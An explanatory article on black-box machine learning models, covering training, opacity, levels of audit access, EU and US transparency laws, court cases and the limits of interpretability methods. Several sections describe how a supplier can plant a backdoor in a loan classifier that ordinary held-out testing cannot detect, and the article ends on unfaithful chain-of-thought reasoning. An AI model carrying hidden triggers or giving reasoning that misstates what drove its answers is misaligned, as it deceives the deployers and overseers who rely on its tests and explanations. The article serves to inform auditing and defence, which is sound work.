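# Black-box machine learning models: what transparency laws and held-out tests can and cannot reveal

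## What makes a trained model a black box

A black-box model is a machine learning model whose users can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell how it turns one into the other. The model is a function that takes an input, such as a loan application or a question typed into a chatbot, and returns an output, such as a decision or a paragraph of text. A computer, not a programmer, produced this function by training, which means adjusting a set of numbers, often a very large one, until the outputs fitted a collection of examples. Many organisations, such as banks that use loan-approval models, buy a model from the supplier that trained it and then have to decide how far to trust it.

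### How training sets the weights

A programmer who writes a lending rule by hand chooses its conditions: refuse the loan, say, if repayments would exceed a third of the applicant's income. A machine learning developer chooses only a general form of function with adjustable numbers in it, called weights, and leaves an algorithm to find their values. In one of the simplest forms, the model multiplies each figure on the application by a weight, adds up the results and approves the loan if the total is above zero:

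score = w₁ × income + w₂ × age + w₃ × amount requested + b

The developer starts with arbitrary weights and a stock of past applications, each with a label that records the right answer. The training algorithm runs the applications through the model and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels. For each weight it then works out the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

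new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The algorithm, called gradient descent, repeats this many times until the loss stops falling. The final value of w₂ is whatever made the loss small in combination with the other weights, and no person chose it.

A person can still interpret a model defined by four numbers. If w₃ is negative, for example, asking for more money counts against the applicant. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, stacks many such sums in layers. Each layer computes its sums from the previous layer's results, applies a simple non-linear operation to them and passes them on. The intermediate values the network computes for an input are called activations. Large language models have billions of weights, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise as a reason.

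A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a model with enough weights can fit the quirks of its examples as well as the general pattern. Developers guard against this problem, called overfitting, by dividing their data. The European Union's AI Act defines the usual three sets in law, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definitions. Training data are used to fit the learnable parameters, which are the weights. Validation data are used to evaluate the trained system and tune settings that training does not learn, such as the number of layers or when to stop training. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation to confirm the expected performance before the system goes on the market.

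Developers use validation data to choose between versions of a model, and test data to estimate how often the chosen version errs. If a developer trains twenty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score tends to overstate how well the model performs, because some of its lead over the other versions may be luck. Held-out test data play no part in training or in the choice between versions, so they give an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but only as long as nobody adjusts the model in response to the result.

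The word "validation" is ambiguous because it can mean an activity or a dataset. In banking it usually means the activity. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) reports that the guidance US bank regulators issued in April 2026 covers "model validation and monitoring", where validation means checking that a model is fit for its use. Two such activities need separate names. Data validation is checking that a dataset's format, ranges, labels, origin and coverage are what they should be. Model validation is checking that a trained model behaves as it should on the inputs it will receive. A developer can validate the data thoroughly and still know little about how the model will behave.

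### Burrell's three sources of opacity

A model is opaque when people cannot tell how it reaches its outputs. Jenna Burrell, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) that there are three kinds of opacity, each with a different cause.

A trained model can be a black box for three reasons. The first is deliberate secrecy, when a company hides its model to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the rules. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people affected by a model cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between how models compute and how people reason. Training optimises over a great many quantities at once, and nothing in the procedure favours solutions that a person could follow. An expert with access to every weight could trace the millions of calculations behind a refused loan and still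 not be able to explain the refusal.

Keeping a model secret is a company's choice, so a law can, in principle, require the company to disclose it. But most existing disclosure duties cover documents about the model and don't require the company to release the weights.

A law can do a little about the lack of literacy. Article 4 of the AI Act, in the July 2026 version that Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, obliges companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate the systems on their behalf, but they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Act's definition of AI literacy also mentions affected persons, but this duty does not extend to them. Under Article 4, a bank might give its credit officers a training course, but it would owe no such support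 to an applicant they turn down.

Disclosure cannot fix this mismatch. If a legislature ordered a supplier to publish every weight and every training example, the model would be just as hard to follow as it was when secret. A legislature could instead forbid complex models for certain decisions and require something like the four-number score above. That would replace the opaque model with a different, possibly less accurate one, but it would not explain the original.

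### What an examiner can get access to

"Black box" also has a narrower meaning, based on what an examiner is allowed to access rather than what anyone understands. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort access into levels, taking most of their terms from software testing.

| Access | What the examiner gets | What it makes possible |
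|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Test sets, hand-made attempts to provoke failures, automated searches that work from outputs alone |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or a few activations | Searches for failures that use this information as a guide |
| De facto white-box | Runs any process on the model but cannot copy the weights | Nearly everything that white-box access allows |
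| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients (the slopes used in training), and the ability to train the model further | Much stronger searches for failures, study of the internal mechanism, further training to bring out dormant behaviour |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation, source code, training data, the developer's own test findings | Review of data and methods, better-aimed tests |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other four levels, which are ordered from less access to more. An examiner may have the supplier's full documentation and no way to run the model, or the reverse. Disclosure laws mostly require this kind of access, and how informative it is varies a good deal. Casper and colleagues point out that a model card, a short summary of a model, is less informative than comprehensive records of training and testing.

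*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the weakest form of access to a trained model but also the necessary minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. A query shows what the system does, whereas documents describe what its developer meant to build. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box methods are unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets miss, such as backdoors, because an examiner can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. These positions are compatible. Black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient, because a query gives accurate evidence about the input the examiner tried but only indirect evidence about the rest.

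White-box access does not amount to understanding, either. A bank with a model's complete weights on its own computers has white-box access, but the model may still be fully opaque in Burrell's last sense, the mismatch between the model's mathematics and human reasoning.

The table uses "white-box" and "black-box" to describe what the person checking a model can see, as work on detecting tampered models usually does. In the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the terms instead describe how much an attacker knows about the system.

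### Errors and compromises

All models make mistakes. A loan model rejects some applicants who would have repaid and approves some who will not, because the training data included too few similar applicants, the economy has changed since the data were collected, or the application form leaves out information needed to predict repayment. These errors are accidental, in that nobody chose which applicants they would affect.

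A compromise is a deliberate alteration that makes a model misbehave. NIST uses the term "integrity violation" for an attack that forces a system to perform badly at its intended task and produce the predictions the attacker wants. An attacker who controls part of the training data can insert or modify examples (data poisoning), and one who controls the model can alter its weights directly (model poisoning). An attacker who controls the source code can tamper with the training program, including its random number generator. NIST notes that this route matters particularly when a company outsources training to a more powerful party. A supplier may control the training data, the model and the source code at once.

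Some compromises degrade a model on all inputs, and ordinary testing will show the damage. A targeted compromise makes the model misbehave only on chosen inputs. A backdoor is a targeted compromise that acts when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In NIST's example, an attacker can poison an image recognition model so that adding a small square of white pixels to any picture produces the label the attacker wants. The model works normally on pictures without the square. Its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, known as clean accuracy, can be as good as that of an uncompromised model.

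High accuracy on clean inputs helps an attacker hide a backdoor. NIST notes in its entry on trojans, a near-synonym for backdoors, that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, because a common trigger would hurt the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. A random sample of ordinary inputs will probably not contain such a rare trigger.

Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Unlike backdoors, they can exist for a model nobody has tampered with, because they exploit weaknesses that training left by accident. An outsider has to search for these weaknesses, whereas the person who planted a backdoor already knows how to trigger it. The two may look the same to the bank, because in either case a slightly odd application is approved when it should not have been.

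European legislators treat these problems as distinct. The recitals to the July 2026 amendment of the AI Act (Council of the European Union, 2026) list poor accuracy, vulnerability to attacks by third parties and lack of transparency separately among the risks that the rules for high-risk systems address. Under the Act, the company that develops a system and places it on the market is its "provider", and the bank that uses it is a "deployer". An outsider who tampers with the model is a third party, but a provider that tampers with its own model is not, and the provider also writes the technical documentation.

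### The bank and its supplier

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a company called Snoogle, which may be malicious. The classifier uses a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount to decide whether to approve the loan. To check the accuracy that Snoogle claims, the bank tests the classifier on a small held-out sample of the sort of applications it expects to receive. (Goldwasser and colleagues call this sample "validation data"; the AI Act would call it testing data.) The check is easy to run, and Snoogle would find it hard to lie about accuracy.

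Snoogle can also build the classifier so that a slight change to any customer's profile guarantees approval, and then sell a "profile-cleaning" service. Snoogle tells paying customers which details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount they request, and the altered application looks like any other to a loan officer.

Goldwasser and colleagues give no figures for the bank example, so suppose the bank buys a finished model and tests it on 10,000 past applications that the supplier has never seen and for which the bank has the right answers on file. The model gets 500 wrong, which matches the 5% error rate the supplier promised. Suppose also that the supplier has planted a crude backdoor that approves any request for an amount ending in 13.57. If none of the 10,000 applications asks for such an amount, the model gives the same answers it would have given without the backdoor,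 so the bank cannot detect the backdoor from its test results.

A bank in the United States would find limited instruction on what to do next. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011, and the Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance discusses products bought from vendors. But according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which issued it jointly with the Federal Reserve and a third regulator, it sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as RegReport quotes the agency. Much therefore depends on the bank's own judgement. Before it uses the model on real customers, it needs to determine what the supplier must disclose about the model and its data, what the test on 10,000 applications established, and whether the model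 could still favour a few chosen applicants despite its 95% accuracy.

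## What transparency laws require developers to disclose

The main transparency laws in Europe and the United States require summaries of training data, technical documentation, accounts of safety testing, and notices that a person is dealing with a machine. Two European provisions also require an explanation of a particular decision. The laws do not require disclosure of a model's weights. The information the bank or its customers can demand depends on the kind of model and on who is asking.

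The table lists the main duties as they stood at the end of November 2026. A "high-risk" system is one meant for a use that the EU's AI Act singles out, such as judging a person's creditworthiness. A "general-purpose" model is one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots.

| Law | Who must disclose, and to whom | What | Weights? | Reasons for a single output? | Test results? | Applies from |
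|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation responsible for an automated decision, to the person it affects | The logic involved, the significance and the expected consequences | No | Yes | No | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the deployer | Instructions for use: purpose, accuracy, known limits, human oversight | No | Some help with interpreting outputs | Yes, accuracy figures | December 2027 or August 2028 |
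| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers, to people who use a system or see its output | That they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | No | No | No | August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Provider of a general-purpose model, to regulators on request | Technical documentation on design, training, data and energy use | No, only how many there are | No | Yes | August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 53, public summary | Provider of a general-purpose model, to the public | Summary of the training content | No | No | No | August 2025 |
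| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer of a high-risk system, to the person a decision affects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Yes | No | Tied to the high-risk rules |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Provider of a general-purpose model, to the European Commission | Documents on demand, and access to the model for evaluation | Not named, though access can include source code | No | Yes, and the Commission can run its own tests | August 2026 |
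| California, AB 2013 | Developer of a publicly available generative AI system, to the public | Summary of the training datasets | No | No | No | January 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the public and the state | Safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents | No | No | Summaries of risk assessments | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models, to the public and the state | Much the same as SB 53 | No | No | Much the same as SB 53 | January 2027 |

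### What European law gives the bank, its customers and regulators

For the bank, the most useful provision is Article 13 of the AI Act. It requires the supplier of a high-risk system to provide instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy in testing, the circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how it performs on particular groups of people. The instructions must also include relevant information about the training, validation and testing data. This duty covers loan-approval models, but the July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not entitle the bank to any of this information, so the bank has to negotiate for it in the contract.

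The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone has made a decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects. One of its recitals gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If a bank lets a supplier's model refuse applications without human involvement, the bank owes the customer this information, even though the supplier built the model.

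Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human took part. It entitles the affected person to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the amendment postponed the classification rules, so applicants may find it hard to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

Article 50 requires much less. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Neither notice has to include information about how the system works.

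Providers of general-purpose models have had heavier duties since August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 53, providers must write technical documentation and keep it ready for regulators. Annex XI requires it to cover the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices, the type and origin of the training data, the computing power used and the energy consumed. Providers must also document how they tested the model and the results. The public gets only a summary of the training content, for which the Commission issued a template in July 2025. Providers that release a model under an open-source licence and publish its weights do not have to write the technical documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Legislators treated published weights as a partial substitute for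 documentation, although people cannot tell how a model works by reading its weights.

Regulators can see more than the public can. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. Under Article 91 it can demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs. If that is not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Access can be through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A programming interface gives only black-box access, but the other means could extend to white-box access. For personal data, the GDPR lets each national data protection authority obtain all the information it needs for its tasks.

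### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case on the GDPR right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. It began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind the score. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her, which was, in essence, that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company, in a ruling that became final. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible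 for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough, although it had supplied no new information since the ruling. CK then sued over the enforcement, and the Administrative Court in Vienna had to determine exactly what information the company had to give her.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
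- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value the company had assigned to CK on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to disclose a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answers. The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual profiling had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

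The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, but it did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the right, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain its calculation even if the calculation is complex. If the real profiling differed from the "equal weighting" account, the company had to explain how it had reached its result.

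The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the outcome. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. The bank could produce one for its loan model with only black-box access, by rerunning a refused application with higher and higher incomes until the model approves it. Nobody at the bank would have to understand the model, so the bank could largely meet the right to an explanation even if the model is opaque. Counterfactual explanations are less useful for detecting tampering, because bank staff would vary the income or the age and would have no reason to try a hidden trigger such as a loan amount ending in 13.57.

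The Court of Justice ruled that a company cannot withhold information just by claiming it is a trade secret. The company must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. The same rule applies to other people's data, which would include the list of scores the expert had asked for. An Austrian provision that generally excluded access wherever a trade secret was at stake was therefore unlawful. Someone who suspects that an explanation is false will often need an authority or a judge to compare it with the real calculation.

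### The American laws and *xAI v. Bonta*

California's AB 2013 concerns datasets only. It applies to generative AI systems, meaning those that produce text, images and similar content, and it covers releases since January 2022, including free ones. The developer must post a summary on its website that covers twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
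3. the number of data points, for which ranges are allowed;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the data;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. any cleaning or processing, and its purpose;
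10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues;
11. when it first used them;
12. whether it used synthetic data.

AB 2013 exempts systems used solely for security, flying aircraft or national defence. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that the law does not require developers to disclose a system's architecture or the full contents of a dataset. A bank that buys a loan classifier receives no disclosures under AB 2013, because the law covers only generative AI.

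SB 53, another California law, deals with catastrophic risk. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote in early 2026 to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

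Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets without compensation in violation of the Fifth, and is unconstitutionally vague. It posted a limited summary of its own the day after suing. District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026.

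According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI's trade-secret claim failed at this stage because it was too abstract. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The vagueness claim also failed, partly because xAI had used "dataset", the word it called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

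xAI's speech claim came closest to succeeding. American courts apply different levels of scrutiny to laws that compel speech. Strict scrutiny requires the state to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it, and few laws survive it. Commercial speech gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a law no more extensive than necessary. Judge Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, since they help people decide which AI product to use. He thought it implausible that the summaries would be useless to every consumer. Even so, he found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but to get an injunction it had to show that it was likely to win.

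xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard argument on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of the company's case and cited recent decisions in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. California's side had a difficult moment too. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for California would leave the constitutional claims undecided.

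The climate decision suggests which disclosures courts might allow states to require. Holland & Knight's *Proceed With Caution* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit ruled on 9 November on two Californian laws about climate reporting. The court let the state require companies to report their direct emissions and those from the energy they buy, which it regarded as factual commercial disclosures. But it found that the state likely cannot constitutionally require them to report emissions elsewhere in the value chain or climate-related financial risk, because this probably compels speech on politically fraught subjects. Most of AB 2013's twelve topics look like the first kind of disclosure, since they are facts about the developer's own data. SB 53 may be more exposed, because assessing catastrophic risk involves judgement on a contested subject. No court has yet ruled on that comparison.

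Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports similar worries among legal experts. SB 53, the RAISE Act and a comparable Illinois law would also be at risk if the judges applied strict scrutiny and struck down AB 2013. California wants the court to apply a more lenient test than Judge Bernal did. Transformer interviewed two supporters of the law, and both thought the company was unlikely to win.

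### Gaps in specification, enforcement and impact

Even if California wins, the summaries may not be useful. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that laws on training data fall short of their aims because of a specification gap, an enforcement gap and an impact gap.

The specification gap is the gap between a law's goal and the information it requires. For example, an illustrator may want to know whether a developer trained on one of her drawings. AB 2013 may give her the name of a source and a collection period, but she needs a way to ask whether the drawing is in the dataset, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that mandates one. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represent a population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset, and the summaries provide neither. Even that data would not settle whether the model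 is biased, because a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer can, for instance, correct for skewed data during training by giving more weight to examples from a minority.

Some of the vagueness in AB 2013 comes from compromises made to pass it. After industry groups objected, legislators changed "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary", allowed ranges in place of exact numbers and confined the bill to generative AI.

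A law can require companies to disclose information without anyone being able to make them do so truthfully. Advocates often compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, and Shen and colleagues extend the comparison to show how weak enforcement can be. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped verifying labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

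AB 2013 has even weaker enforcement provisions. It names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement will probably rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which has civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Breaches of the AI Act's transparency rules can bring fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A private plaintiff in California would have to show a financial loss from the failure to disclose, which is harder than showing a loss from the use of her work. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books also gives evidence to the people who might sue it, so some developers may rationally prefer the small penalty. However, Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law.

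A truthful disclosure may not change what developers do, a problem called the impact gap. For it to do so, enough buyers to matter to the developer must understand the information and have an alternative to switch to. If every capable model was trained on much of the internet, a buyer who dislikes that practice has no alternative. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After US law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods began to list it because over-reporting was less risky than leaving it out.

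OpenAI's first summary under AB 2013 is a short document that lists broad categories such as publicly available data, data from partners and synthetic data. Google covered all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, in one brief statement, but admitted that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail of the three, but Shen and colleagues judged none of the summaries specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

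Their argument is strongest on specification, where anyone can compare the statute with its stated purpose. Their argument about impact is more of a prediction. They were writing just as AB 2013 came into effect, so their evidence comes from home loans, privacy notices and food labels, and nobody yet knows whether developers will respond the same way.

### Checking a data disclosure against the model

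An inspector can test a food label by sending the food to a laboratory. Testing a data disclosure by examining the trained model for traces of the data is very hard, for reasons that Shen and colleagues explain.

A model can memorise a passage and never produce it. Researchers who try to extract training text recover only some of it, so failing to extract a book does not prove that the developer left it out of the training data. Successful extraction is not conclusive either. Liu and other researchers showed in 2025 that a language model can complete a passage word for word without having trained on it, by piecing the text together from fragments. And since the same material often appears in several sources, a model that reproduces an article may have learned it from a licensed archive or from an unlicensed copy.

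An examiner can get statistical evidence that a developer used the data it listed by checking whether the model predicts those texts better than comparable texts it was not trained on. Confirming that the list is complete is much harder, because the examiner has to guess what is missing before testing for it. This gives a developer that wants to hide a dataset an advantage over anyone trying to find it.

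Querying a model cannot establish whether the people in a dataset consented, or whether the workers who labelled it received the pay that the developer reported, because these facts leave no trace in the model. For such claims, regulators would have to inspect the developer's records or wait for a complaint from someone who knows they are false.

There are partial remedies. The owner of a text can plant unusual strings in it and later test whether a model has learned them. Cryptographers are working on ways for a developer to commit to a dataset before training and prove afterwards that it used only those data. Both approaches require preparation before training, so they help little with models that already exist.

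The bank therefore could not confirm by querying the loan model that the supplier had trained it on, say, 200,000 genuine applications from 2019 to 2024. It would need to see the data and the training records.

### What disclosure can do without making a model intelligible

Defenders of these laws mostly do not claim that disclosure makes a model understandable. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label, which a shopper with an allergy can use without knowing any food chemistry. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in support of the law. In the brief, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that large developers control nearly all information about how they build their systems, and that disclosure laws let people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

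According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), another brief, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy and others, warns that personal information, illegal material or benchmark contamination (test questions that have leaked into the training data) can go unnoticed when developers don't disclose their data. This is a fair reason to want to know about the data, but a high-level summary may not reveal these problems, since a developer that wants to hide them can leave them out.

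Whitmer and Rashkovich have a similar difficulty with their best example, which supports a stronger law than AB 2013, the one they are defending. Researchers discovered child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the early text-to-image models. The public knows about it only because outsiders could inspect the dataset, and AB 2013 would not have given them that access.

Defenders of disclosure laws have a stronger argument in accountability. A published disclosure commits the developer to an account that journalists, competitors and regulators can compare with other evidence, and a false one can lead to legal action. Shen and colleagues accept this argument and recommend writing disclosure laws with these intermediaries in mind, because ordinary consumers will rarely read the documents.

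In CK's case, for example, the company's explanation told her almost nothing about how the score worked, but it implied that she was a good credit risk when the company had rated her a bad one. She could point out the contradiction without understanding the formula, and it helped take her case to the EU's highest court. The bank could use disclosure in the same way by requiring the supplier to state in the contract how it trained the model, how accurate the model is and that nobody built hidden behaviour into it. If one of those statements were false, the bank would have a claim against the supplier, but it would first have to discover that the statement was false.

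## Why a fully disclosed model can remain opaque

Suppose the supplier gives the bank the weights, the training program and every training example, which is much more than any transparency law requires. Bank staff might still be unable to understand a decision, depending on how many calculations produced it and what the intermediate results represented.

### A network small enough to read

Some neural networks are easy to understand. Consider one that checks joint loan applications, which need two signatures. The input x₁ is 1 if the first applicant has signed and 0 if not, and x₂ records the same for the second applicant. The network has two intermediate units, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y:

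h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2 × h₂

The expression max(0, …) turns a negative sum into zero and leaves any other sum unchanged. Only four inputs are possible, so a table can list them all.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 only when exactly one applicant has signed, in which case the bank needs to ask for the missing signature. The weights make h₁ count the signatures and make h₂ positive only when both are present. Subtracting h₂ twice then cancels the count of two. This explanation is complete because it accounts for every weight and predicts every output.

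A different network gives the same four outputs. Let h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂. The unit h₁ detects when only the first applicant has signed, and h₂ detects when only the second has. Neither unit counts anything. Somebody who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell which network the bank was running. An account of a model can therefore match every output and still be wrong about how the model works.

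### What changes with billions of weights

The signature network is readable because it has few units and each does a job that a person can name. A large language model has billions of weights, too many for anyone to read in the same way. If every unit had one job, researchers could still label the units one by one, perhaps with software. But Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a language model's units typically perform many seemingly unrelated functions. Researchers think this happens partly because of superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units and so cannot give each concept its own unit.

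A small example shows how superposition can work. Suppose a network has only two activations, a and b, to represent three kinds of existing debt. Training might settle on this code:

| Debt | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 1 | 0 |
| Car loan | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Student loan | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit can detect a car loan by computing max(0, −0.5 × a + 0.87 × b), which is about 1 for a car loan and 0 for a mortgage or a student loan. Similar units can detect the other two debts, so two activations are enough for three concepts as long as each applicant has only one of the debts. If an applicant has both a mortgage and a car loan, the activations add up to a = 0.5 and b = 0.87, and the detectors for those two debts each give 0.5 instead of 1. This interference causes few errors if the concepts rarely occur together.

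An examiner who looked only at activation *a* would find it positive for mortgages and negative for two other kinds of debt, a combination that is hard to name. The car loan has no unit of its own because it is represented by a pattern across both activations. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, and the examiner has no table showing what the patterns represent. Publishing the weights would give the bank all the numbers but not their meanings, so it would still need a way to explain the model's decisions.

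### Scores for the importance of each input

Feature-importance methods give each input a score for its contribution to a particular output. The best known, LIME and SHAP, can work with black-box access alone.

LIME makes many altered copies of an application, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from a reference application, switches the inputs to the applicant's real values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. An input's score is the average change in the output when that input is switched, taken over all possible orders.

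The signature network shows how much such scores can leave out. When both applicants have signed, the output is 0. Suppose the reference is an application that nobody has signed. Whichever signature SHAP adds first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other lowers it back to 0. Each signature comes first in half the orders, so its average contribution is zero. If the reference is instead the average over all four possible applications, each signature scores −0.25. LIME gives each signature a score of zero if it weights the four cases equally, and a negative score if it gives more weight to the cases closest to this one.

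The scores are all calculated correctly, but they disagree because each method, with its particular settings, compares the application with something different. No pair of separate scores can express the rule "exactly one signature", because the rule is about a combination. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) argue more generally in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* that explanations like these may name a few important variables but don't show how the model uses them.

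In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matched the model completely, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and a refused customer cannot know whether hers is one of them.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS in which race mattered, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, and that race could seem to matter only because it correlates with age and criminal history in the data. ProPublica's approximation could then predict the scores well without using the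 same inputs, much as the two signature networks produce the same outputs by different means. She would call such approximations "summaries of predictions". Her argument does not show that COMPAS is unbiased, since outsiders still cannot see how its scores relate to race.

Rudin's argument is strongest against simple models meant to stand in for a complex one, and weaker against a narrow claim about one case. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified" is exactly true if the bank reruns the application with that change and the model approves it. Rudin objects that the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest one for a given person to make, which is a fair criticism of the statement's usefulness but doesn't make it false.

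### The reasoning a language model writes down

A loan classifier returns only a decision. A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, in a passage called a chain of thought. If the bank used a language model to assess applications, staff could read the reasons it gave for recommending a refusal. But the passage would help them only if it was faithful, meaning that it described what determined the answer.

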